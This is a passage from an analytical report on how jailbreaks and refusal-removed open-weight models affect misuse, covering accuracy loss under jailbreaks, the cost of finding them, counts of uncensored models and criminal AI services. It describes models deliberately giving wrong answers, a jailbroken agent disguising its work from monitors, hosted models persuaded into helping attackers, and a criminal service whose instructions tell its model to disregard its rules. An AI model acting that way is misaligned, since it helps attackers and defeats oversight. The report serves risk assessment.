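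Wrong answers under a jailbreak may also be deliberate rather than a sign of lost ability. The models in Wu and colleagues' collection made mistakes on purpose as an alternative to refusing. If a model does the same under a jailbreak, its wrong answers come from its safety training, but a test of accuracy would not distinguish them from lost ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* observes that plausible but wrong information often hinders people more than a plain refusal does. That would again hurt beginners most, because they are the least able to spot the mistake. It would also hurt a legitimate student whose question the model had misjudged.

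### StrongREJECT and AgentHarm

Two studies from 2024 had already looked for this loss and reached different results. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open-weight model trained not to refuse. Dolphin answers forbidden questions anyway, so a jailbreak can't make it more willing, and any change in the quality of its answers must come from the jailbreak. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 171 harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

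*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found hardly any loss in performance. It tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, on 110 malicious tasks such as ordering a fake passport. Each task has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. A jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it didn't refuse and 82% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o's scores were 84.2% and 89.9%, a jailbreak tax of about 6%.

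The results probably differ because the studies tested different things. The main *AgentHarm* result comes from a single jailbreak that left the task's wording intact, a kind that later reduced performance little in tests by Nikolić and colleagues. The tasks are also easy by design, and mostly require the agent to use simulated tools correctly and in the right order. Souly and colleagues averaged over many jailbreaks, including some that made the question very hard to read. Alexandra Souly worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival groups.

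*AgentHarm* also reports a small exception, in which the loss did come from safety training. GPT-4o sometimes began a malicious task but then wrote a respectful message where the user had asked for an insulting one, so its training was still hindering the attacker after the jailbreak had apparently worked.

Whether jailbroken answers are worse also depends on what counts as a good answer. StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built, gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two marks, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing. They singled out two jailbreaks as effective by this measure, and one of them later caused the 91% loss in school mathematics. An answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong, which doesn't matter to some attackers. The jailbreak tax may not affect a fraudster who needs an email that sounds right, but it would greatly affect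 somebody who needs a correct calculation.

Attackers can also recover much of the loss by trying many jailbreaks. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the best single jailbreak averaged about 0.74 out of 1 on each of three models. An attacker who tried all 37 jailbreaks on every question and kept the best answer would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. But the attacker would have to recognise the best answer, which is easier with an email than with a laboratory procedure.

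### Newer models lose less

The models in all these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and most answered without long reasoning. Anthropic repeated the measurement on newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people experienced in attacking deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

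The table gives accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and the average share of accuracy lost across all five tests.

| Model | GPQA, no jailbreak | GPQA, average under jailbreaks | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 8% |

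The contrast is larger after adjusting for guessing, which would score 25% on GPQA. Haiku 4.5 started 39.6 points above that level and lost almost two-thirds of its margin, while Opus 4.6 lost less than a tenth of its margin.

This contradicts, or at least limits, the 2025 finding that bigger models do no better. Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the text of the question, and the weaker Claude models often failed to decipher it. The earlier study compared three sizes of one generation of Llama, with a different set of jailbreaks, so both results can be right. Opus 4.6 has since been superseded, and if the trend has continued, its successors lose even less.

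An attacker cares more about the accuracy that remains after a jailbreak than about the percentage lost. On GPQA, Opus 4.6 scored higher under an average jailbreak than Opus 4.5 did without one.

Jailbroken models lost more accuracy on reasoning than on recall. Across the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires remembering facts. Nearly two-thirds of Opus 4.6's total loss came from one test of planning multi-step DNA cloning, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that processing the jailbreak uses up some of the capacity the model needs for reasoning, but they didn't test this, and five tests are too few to establish the pattern.

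Agents may lose considerably more. In a preliminary experiment, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked on open-ended biology tasks by searching the web and delegating work to copies of itself. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%, and nine jailbreaks reduced this by an average of 40%. The tasks were much harder than those in *AgentHarm*, and many of the jailbreaks required the agent to disguise its work throughout. However, between about a quarter and three-quarters of its steps reverted to plain text, which a real monitor could have read. The 40% figure is therefore rough. The loss might be smaller with a better-adapted jailbreak, or larger if the agent kept up the disguise throughout.

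Under the strongest jailbreak in the set, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy on the questions. The same jailbreak got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier on the three Claude models that Anthropic protects this way. Zhu and colleagues found that versions tuned to evade the classifier better did no more damage to the answers. Most of the other jailbreaks did not get past the current classifiers, so the 8% average mostly reflects attacks that would fail today.

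Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. This conclusion is more credible because it is unflattering to Anthropic's own safeguards. But the evidence is indirect, because the graded questions were harmless and the team assumed that the results carry over to harmful requests.

In the earlier formula, V · s · (1 − j) − c, lowering the jailbreak tax from 30% to 2% would raise what the attacker keeps from 30 to 44 (100 × 0.5 × 0.98 − 5), if nothing else changed. A tax of 40%, as in the agent experiment, would lower it to 25. Most of the attacker's loss in that example came from refusals, so safeguards can still be useful when the jailbreak tax is low, but they have to work mainly by stopping people from getting past the refusals.

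### Time, money and the risk of being noticed

Accuracy scores don't include the effort of finding a working jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the first in about ten minutes, using an attack it already knew, but needed over seven hours for the second. The institute's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also describes a roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed, and says every system tested remained vulnerable. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

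The protection is uneven even within one model. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the improvement mainly to companies investing in particular defences rather than to models getting smarter. Companies have invested most where the possible harm is greatest, so someone planning a fraud may face hardly any extra effort.

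It took experts this long, and a beginner working alone might need far longer. But a universal jailbreak is reusable. If it takes seven hours to find and then works for 100 requests, it adds about four minutes to each. Over a long project the added effort is minor, at least until the company discovers the jailbreak and blocks it.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every field tested, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The components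 of some successful attacks were available on public forums, where FAR.AI thinks a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

The dollar amounts apply to an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools, and someone with more expertise could probably spend less. Still, $14,000 is a serious obstacle for a curious teenager but trivial for a state. Like the loss of accuracy, this expense most hinders people with the fewest resources, unless they use Grok instead.

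Failed attempts also give the provider a chance to notice the attacker. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), GPT-5 read the user's side of 91 jailbreak attempts and recognised 65.9% of them, or 78.0% when it was also given a list of known types. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance of going unnoticed, three in a row would go unnoticed about 4% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other and a method that goes unnoticed once will probably do so again. As with refusals, many of the flagged users would be innocent, because attackers are so rare.

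Detection hurts an attacker only if the provider acts on it. A casual user who is banned loses an account and perhaps a payment method, while a more organised attacker may have other accounts ready. Attackers can also do without jailbreaks by splitting a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They found monitoring more promising when it covered a user's requests together over time, which requires the provider to track what everybody asks.

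## Who makes and uses unrestricted models, and do those models lose ability?

Instead of jailbreaking a hosted model, an attacker can download one of thousands of free unrestricted models, most of them made by individuals and small teams. Removing a model's refusals usually changes its test scores by no more than a point or two, though some alterations lower them far more. The attacker therefore gets nearly everything the original open-weight model could do, with almost no jailbreak tax and no account that a provider could close. Ordinary users can download the same models, and some have good reasons to.

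### How many unrestricted models exist

Most counts cover Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original unrestricted models that appeared there between January 2024 and early March 2026. An original is a model whose safety behaviour somebody deliberately changed. Other users made 8,164 compressed copies of these, an average of 2.4 per original. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on an ordinary computer.

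At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Together, the accounts published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before a program that automates the alteration came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One belongs to a team that takes requests from the public. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, few of them unrestricted. Only 24% of producers also publish copies, and 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and copiers coordinate.

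Companies take part too. One paid a well-known producer to make an unrestricted model and now sells access to it. Hobbyists have made 73 copies of that model.

### Why removing one model achieves little

Each copy of an unrestricted model is a complete, working model. If Hugging Face deletes the original, people can still download copies published by other accounts. If it deletes those too, anyone who saved the files can upload them again under another name or on another site. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found that 33% of the unrestricted models they identified on Hugging Face had already spread to five other platforms.

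Originals have an average of 2.4 copies each, but the number varies widely. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each on average, while the other originals averaged about 1.9. Some originals may have no copies, and deleting one of those early could still make it unavailable. But some copiers take requests, so the most popular models probably have the most copies and are the hardest to remove.

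10a Labs considers copying the most concentrated stage of the supply, because a few accounts make so many of the copies. Acting against those accounts would affect more files than acting against producers, but it might not make many models unavailable, since other accounts may have copied the same ones. One of the three largest copiers, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, and 10a Labs says copies of that account's models persist elsewhere.

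Deleting copies would mostly hinder beginners who can't compress a model themselves, whether they want it for fraud or for writing fiction. The jailbreak tax also falls mainly on beginners.

### Why the counts differ

A third survey, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), found 8,608 repositories (pages where somebody publishes a model's files). The three totals measure different things, although they look similar.

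| Survey | Data up to | Total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Altered models and models that never had safeguards, identified through their links to other models and to training data |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models whose names, tags or descriptions suggest missing safeguards |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets |

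None of these figures is a count of distinct models. Compressed versions make up 74.5% of the models Lin and colleagues found. Without them, about 2,950 remain, fairly close to the 3,471 originals in the later survey.

Much of the remaining difference comes from what each study counts. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, including some that nobody altered. Their most popular example is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without refusal training. 10a Labs counts originals only if somebody deliberately removed the safeguards. Lin and colleagues also include models from as early as March 2022, almost two years before the 10a Labs data begin.

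The search methods also affect the counts. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", which can pick up role-play models that still refuse dangerous requests and miss altered models whose names contain none of those words. 10a Labs used an AI classifier to check its search results, and the classifier rejected 30% of them. Nobody checked the classifier's decisions against human judgement, so 10a Labs' total is uncertain too.

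The definition affects downloads even more than totals. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across the whole collection, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model. The ten most downloaded models in the survey by Lin and colleagues had about 85 million downloads combined, but several of those are unaltered base models. One person may download the same model many times, so these figures don't show how many people downloaded the models.

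### Unrestricted models still refuse some requests

To see whether the label was accurate, Sokhansanj gave 20 altered models and five unaltered ones 50 unsafe requests, on topics such as election disinformation and fraud. In the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. The published version gives 80.0% and 19.2%. These later figures are probably more accurate, because that version's judge model agreed with human labels on 99.7% of 300 sampled answers when judging whether a model had complied.

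Partial answers count as compliance, and a compliant answer isn't necessarily correct. Model size made no clear difference to compliance, as some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. The altered models produced errors or nonsense 3.2% of the time, while the unaltered ones never did.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on 84 unrestricted models from their survey. These answered 69% of harmful requests without using a typical refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. The two tests used different requests and detected refusals differently, but in both, unrestricted models still failed to answer between a fifth and a third of requests. An attacker can often get around that by trying another model, without the risk of having an account closed.

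### What people use them for

These models run on private computers, so nobody can see what most people ask them. Researchers have instead studied published software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use an unrestricted model, recommend one or have one as the default. Of these, 37% were for general-purpose chat, 16% were security tools and 16% were for document processing. The rest included applications for role-play, adult stories and programming.

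An AI classifier labelled 411 of the applications, or 25%, explicitly malicious. It labelled the other 1,232 ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The malicious group covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a program for writing violent fiction. The classification has no harmless group, so even a tool for summarising court records would presumably count as ambiguous.

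Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 GitHub applications by hand. The reviewers judged most of the applications benign and 14, or 6%, malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling. The gap between this 6% and 10a Labs' 25% probably comes more from different searches and definitions than from any change in behaviour. Lin and colleagues searched only for model names, while 10a Labs also searched for words describing what an application does.

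Lin and colleagues linked 52 commercial websites to unrestricted models and classed 43 as malicious. But they treat adult role-play as a cybercriminal activity, and 37 of the 52 sites offered it. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Much adult fiction is legal, but users of one role-play service, which had more than 14,000 active users, reportedly shared prompts involving child sexual abuse.

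The 25% figure is also a share of applications, not users, so it can't serve as an estimate of how many users are malicious. An abandoned hacking tool counts as much as a chat program with thousands of users, and many people use a model directly rather than through a published application. The figure is still evidence that malicious use is common enough to find easily.

### Legitimate reasons to want one

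*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) gives several reasons for removing a model's refusals ("abliteration" is a common name for one way of doing this). Writers may want scenes of war, abuse or murder that an ordinary model won't write. Researchers may want to study a model's biases without refusals interfering, or to simulate human behaviour that isn't always polite. Security testing is another reason, and *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) points out that refusals can block a tester who has permission to attack a system.

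Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives other reasons for making or using unrestricted models. Police may use an altered model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. The developer of a program for removing refusals objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and said this creates a stifling intellectual climate.

Privacy is a weaker reason for removing refusals. A lawyer who wants to keep a client's documents away from an AI company can run an unaltered open-weight model, which is just as private. The lawyer needs an unrestricted model only if the unaltered one refuses to process the documents, perhaps because they describe a violent crime.

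Most of these reasons are complaints that models refuse too much. A developer who reduces over-refusal therefore removes some of the legitimate demand for unrestricted models, and stricter refusals probably increase it. The objection to a company deciding what is acceptable would remain no matter how rarely the model refused.

### What removing refusals does to other abilities

If removing refusals badly damaged a model, safety training would protect against misuse even after someone had undone it. Three studies compared models' scores before and after refusals were removed. Young tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes a check on six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The largest comparison, in Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), covers 42 altered versions of ten models.

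| Study | Ability tested | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Young, 2025 | School mathematics | +1.5 to −18.8 |
| Young, 2025 | General knowledge and common sense | +0.2 to −1.6 |
| *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* | General knowledge | +0.7 to −2.1 |
| Young, 2026 | Average of five tests, including reasoning and programming | +0.9 to −4.2 |

The 18.8-point loss is an exception: Yi-1.5-9B fell from 70.9% to 52.1% in school mathematics under one method of removing refusals. The same model scored 72.4% under a second method and 70.5% under a third, so the damage came from the method and wasn't an unavoidable result of removing refusals. As with jailbreaks, a beginner is more likely than an expert to end up with a damaged version.

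Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The mathematics scores have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The scores in the check on six models have a similar margin, since each comes from 1,000 questions, and four of the six rose slightly.

One reason to doubt the 2026 results is that many of the 42 versions still refused often. They refused 31.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with 80.2% for the originals, so a more thorough alteration might do more damage. Versions that other people had already published suggest otherwise. Eight of these refused only 6.4% on average. Four of the eight refused less than Young's best version of the same model, and their average scores had changed by no more than a point.

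Careless or unlucky changes to a model can still reduce its ability substantially. In a separate part of the same study, a modified method lowered average scores by 21.4 points in one model and 8.1 in another.

None of the comparisons shows a large gain, either. If safety training had reduced the models' ability and removing refusals restored it, the altered models should score clearly higher than the originals. The largest average improvement in the 2026 study was 0.9 points. The models may have lost little ability in safety training, or they may have lost ability through forgetting, which removing refusals wouldn't reverse.

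Users do get answers to more harmless questions. In 41 of the 42 altered versions, refusals of 350 harmless requests fell significantly. The exception was a failed alteration that didn't reduce refusals of harmful requests either.

### Security work and judgement

Tests using multiple-choice questions and school mathematics may miss the effects that matter to someone using a model as an agent. Zabihi and Pelaseyed gave security tasks to two newer models, one from DeepSeek and one from the GLM family, and to altered versions published by other people. Of these tasks, 78 required the agent to exploit known flaws in web applications, and 120 required it to reproduce flaws in other software.

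The altered GLM model completed 36 of the 120 software tasks, compared with 22 for the original, and the two tied on the web tasks. The altered DeepSeek model did slightly better than the original on the software tasks and slightly worse on the web tasks, but both differences could be due to chance.

Even GLM's gain is hard to interpret. The original model scored higher in a separate set of results for the same 120 tasks, though those runs used other providers and possibly different versions of the models. An audit of excerpts from the original models' runs found no refusals that could explain the gain, but it covered too little of the text to rule them out. Removing refusals may help an agent that would otherwise refuse, but there is no reason to expect it to make the agent more skilful.

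Some side effects hardly show up on benchmarks. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested altered Gemma and Qwen models on market decisions. Given the same evidence, the altered models bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often than the originals. They also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions. Neither the original nor the altered models could predict the market, so the added optimism did not reflect greater skill.

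That could matter to anyone who relies on a model to find problems in a plan. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism research centre, told Michigan Public that he worries most about altered models egging users on, and described a "bubbly" one that praised the idea of building a bomb. A model that encourages a bad plan may leave a would-be attacker less competent but may also make an isolated person more likely to try.

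For most purposes, removing refusals reduces a model's ability too little to protect anyone. Suppose an open-weight model would be worth 60 to an attacker if it answered everything. An unrestricted version that answers 80% of requests and is 2% less accurate would be worth about 47 (60 × 0.8 × 0.98), minus the cost of running it. Nearly all of that loss comes from the remaining refusals, which the attacker can reduce by choosing another version. How much an attacker gives up therefore depends much more on how good the original open-weight model was than on the accuracy lost by removing refusals.

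Size and compression may also affect a model's ability more than the alteration does. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found, because they run easily on home computers. These models are much weaker than the best models, whether or not their refusals have been removed. The before-and-after benchmark studies only cover models up to 32 billion parameters, so the losses in the largest open-weight models could be different.

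### Should Hugging Face host them?

Hugging Face has drawn criticism for hosting so many of these models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that in July 2026 the platform had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. Stokel-Walker questions whether the company is following its own content policy, and considers the matter more pressing since the chipmaker Nvidia bought it. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told Transformer that such models were "certainly problematic".

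The disagreement is partly about what makes a model unacceptable. Removing a model sold for cyberattacks while leaving thousands of general-purpose ones would fit a rule against models built for harm, but not a rule against models that don't refuse harmful requests. Lin and colleagues take the stricter view that uploading unrestricted models violates Hugging Face's policy. They report that the platform generally acts only after users complain, and that just 16.5% of the models they identified carried its warning that they were not for all audiences.

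A rule based on how a model is marketed is easy to evade, since a seller can comply just by deleting the word "cyberattack" from the description. A rule against models that lack refusals would be harder to evade, but it would also cover models used by novelists and security testers. If it included models that were never trained to refuse, it would cover ordinary base models, which researchers use all the time.

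The case for removal is stronger when a tool has an obvious harmful use and hardly any legitimate one. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog found seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked. Few users have a legitimate need for that, while a text model that answers questions about explosives might help a novelist, a police trainer or a bomber.

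The developer who objected to companies' control over refusals also warned that taking unrestricted models away from the public would leave them to the powerful and "lock in power structure forever". This is a prediction from someone with an obvious interest in the outcome, but well-funded groups could remove refusals themselves. The developer is already working to keep the program available in case platforms take the altered models down. If that works, people could still download an ordinary open-weight model and alter it at home, so a ban on hosting altered models would mostly just delay them.

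## Do criminals choose unrestricted models over stronger restricted ones?

Through 2025, most criminals who used AI seem to have preferred strong hosted models, which they jailbroke or used through someone else's account. In 2026 more people on criminal forums favoured unrestricted models, and at least one new criminal service probably runs on an open-weight model. But in the attacks that investigators have reconstructed, most attackers still used mainstream models. The choice matters because stricter refusals don't affect attackers who switch to a model without them.

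### Reasons for and against

An unrestricted model on a criminal's own computer refuses much less often, and no company keeps a record of the requests or can close the account. The model also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a provider can tighten a hosted model's safeguards at any time. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports similar reasons from people on criminal forums, who want to avoid moderation and bans and to keep their work private.

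Reliability can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a fraudster runs a chatbot on a hosted model, and the provider has a 5% chance each day of noticing and closing the account. The account has only about a 21% chance of lasting 30 days. The fraudster might earn more from a weaker model that runs all month.

The main drawback of unrestricted models is weaker output. Running a large one also takes expensive hardware and some technical skill. In forum discussions that Check Point Research collected, people estimated that a good private model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train. They admitted that without this investment such models "hallucinate a lot" (make things up). One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". These estimates are for training a custom model, whereas a small model that somebody else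 has already altered is free and runs on an ordinary computer.

### What criminal services sell

Many criminals rent access to a chatbot instead of running one. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho reviewed the 2025 market for the security company Trend Micro and found that most services resold jailbroken access to commercial models. They found no service running a model that criminals had built themselves. Training a competitive model is enormously expensive, and exploiting a company's existing model is much cheaper.

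This finding is narrow, because a criminal can use an unrestricted model without building one. Ciancaglini and Sancho acknowledge that some can be downloaded for free, but judge none of them to be as powerful as the model behind Xanthorox, a criminal chatbot that Trend Micro had studied in detail.

Xanthorox's developer announced it in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. It cost $300 a month, paid in cryptocurrency. The developer described it as a custom-built model that ran on private servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and said it was for ethical hacking and security research.

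Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, tested the service and found good reasons to doubt this description. Its standing instructions told the model to disregard its rules, and its additional training seemed to have the same aim. A model built without restrictions would have had no rules to disregard. The chatbot also identified itself as Google's Gemini Pro. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its policy. Xanthorox may have used other companies' models as well.

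Xanthorox wrote effective malicious code, but it couldn't search the web, although its interface had an option for this, and it didn't know about fairly recent software vulnerabilities. Sancho and colleagues think the developer may have avoided web access because Google could have detected and blocked it. If so, Google's monitoring made the service less useful even to customers who had no Google account, an effect that wouldn't show up in a count of refusals. The developer also imposed some rules, threatening to close the account of anyone who used Xanthorox to make phishing sites.

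Sancho and colleagues concluded that locally run models still couldn't match the major companies' models, so criminals had little choice but to jailbreak commercial ones. They were probably right about the best hosted models of 2025, but Xanthorox is a poor example. They inferred from the amount of text it could handle at once that it ran on Gemini Pro 1.0, which Google released in December 2023. Several open-weight models were better by 2025. If the inference is correct, the developer may have chosen Gemini as much to avoid buying hardware as for its ability.

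Trend Micro sells a product that filters malicious requests, and the article on Xanthorox mentions it. The company therefore has an interest in making criminal AI look dangerous. Its finding that a notorious tool was "somewhat underwhelming" is more credible because it goes against that interest.

Reselling continued in 2026. The operators of Kriminal, a chatbot with paid subscriptions from $12.99 to $99 a month, told criminals that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the code of Kriminal's website named xAI's Grok as the main model. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok. The code listed Anthropic's Claude for long documents and two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, for specialist tasks. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) cautions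 that the evidence for Claude is weaker because it comes only from the code.

Grok was also the cheapest of four leading models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. A reseller can use a strong model with weak safeguards instead of choosing between the strongest model and an unrestricted one. One developer's strict refusals may therefore mainly send criminals to a less strict competitor.

Luciferus is a better candidate for a service that really runs on an unrestricted model. The security company Sophos found it advertised on a hacking forum on 24 August 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*). It was priced at $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to about $47 on the service's own website. The seller claimed that the model was proprietary and had 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that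 Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The cheapest version of Luciferus produced source code when Sophos asked for a simple piece of malware, though Sophos did not run the code. Sophos considers the service more stable than a jailbreak because no AI company can patch the model. If Luciferus does run on Qwen, the seller gave up some ability for that stability. But the Qwen link is a low-confidence judgement, which is much weaker evidence than Google's confirmation about Xanthorox, and one service is not enough to show a trend.

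Outsiders often can't tell which model a service runs on. Red Sky Alliance reports that the security company Trellix could not determine whether DarkGPT, another chatbot sold as uncensored, used an altered local model or resold someone else's. The sellers of Xanthorox, Kriminal and Luciferus all claimed to offer more than a jailbroken commercial model. Their adverts are good evidence of what buyers want, but they don't reliably show what the sellers supply.

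Some criminals skip these services and use stolen accounts. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services are often the default at the cheap end of the market. A stolen account gives the criminal a strong model while the victim pays for it. If the provider closes the account, the criminal loses only what the stolen login cost, so the threat of a ban deters these users less than people using their own accounts.

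### What people say on forums

In January and February 2026, Check Point Research saw people of all skill levels on criminal forums exploring models they could run themselves. Few were using them productively, and commercial models remained the better choice even for people with openly malicious aims. But easy jailbreaks for commercial models were disappearing. When people asked for a Claude jailbreak, other users told them that finding new ones was expensive because Anthropic eventually closed the accounts used to find them.

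ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a preference "shifting toward uncensored open-weight models" by about the middle of the year. Many people seemed willing to accept a less capable model if it behaved predictably and didn't depend on a provider. One user of a Russian-language forum complained that GPT models were more heavily censored with each update and had been unusable "for a long time now".

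This may be a real change since the winter, but the two companies read different discussions, and neither reports how many people held each view. Their conclusions may differ partly because they chose different posts.

ReliaQuest also found strong demand for hosted models. AI companies give verified security professionals accounts with fewer restrictions, and criminals want to buy them. One seller advertised such accounts for $140 and then raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. Another forum user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest couldn't verify that the accounts were genuine. Still, buyers who pay hundreds of dollars for a less restricted hosted model when unrestricted models are free must think the hosted one is considerably better. Sophos' *AI in the underground* likewise describes people selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

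Some criminals use both. The security company Cyberoo describes a forum thread in which people combined several models and gave each its own role, instead of looking for a single best one. The thread mentioned Claude and Gemini as well as altered open-weight models. This supports the earlier doubt about whether attackers simply switch to the best alternative. If an attacker uses a hosted model for difficult work that looks harmless and an unrestricted one for the rest, refusals affect only part of the project.

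As Check Point Research points out, forum posts come mostly from less sophisticated criminals, while more capable ones leave far fewer traces. Beginners probably find refusals harder to get past, so forums may exaggerate the appeal of unrestricted models. But forums could also understate it, because the most careful criminals may avoid both forums and hosted models, since both keep records.

ReliaQuest concludes that imperfect safeguards can still be useful, since they can push criminals towards weaker models. This is correct as long as the weaker model does the job worse.

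### What investigators found in real attacks

Attackers' records are better evidence than their opinions. In 2026 Cisco's security research group, Talos, analysed request logs and other files that attackers had left behind while using AI tools. Most attackers got mainstream models to comply with their requests without sophisticated techniques, so they had little reason to switch to a weaker, unrestricted model.

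One Spanish-speaking attacker switched to an unrestricted model after another model refused to help find flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram and handle cryptocurrency. The attacker had spent a long time trying to persuade the first model, but the unrestricted one did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent went on to copy a database with more than 1,300 users. The refusals delayed the attacker, but the unrestricted model was good enough for the attack to succeed.

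Another attacker kept arguing with a hosted model that had begun to refuse. This person knew little about programming but seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, and wanted software to flood websites with traffic. The model had already written a basic working version by the time it started objecting, but every fix after that took more persuasion. An unrestricted model might have saved the attacker much of this effort, so the case suggests people don't always switch when it would help them. They may not know about the alternative or may doubt that it can do the work.

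Unrestricted models are probably used more than these logs show, because the logs come mainly from tools that connect to hosted models. If half of all attackers used local models, but investigators were a tenth as likely to recover their logs, local models would appear in only about 9% of recovered cases. SiliconANGLE reports more than 22 million downloads of models openly labelled as unrestricted in one 30-day period, but nobody knows how many were for crime, so download figures can't correct the undercount.

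Check Point Research found a more skilled developer who had also chosen a commercial product. Working alone, the developer used the paid version of an AI coding tool from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to write VoidLink, a sophisticated set of malware for Linux. The tool produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week, although the project's plan had assumed about 30 weeks of work by three teams. Check Point Research at first thought a whole team had written VoidLink, and it learned of the AI's role only because the developer had left working files exposed. Without such a mistake, investigators might not realise that an attacker had used AI, let alone which model.

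AI companies can see requests to their own models, so their reports are strong evidence that some attackers choose hosted models but little evidence of what other attackers do. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who abuse free trials and repeatedly replace their accounts to get anonymous access to premium models. They would have little reason to go to this trouble if free unrestricted models were just as good for their purposes.

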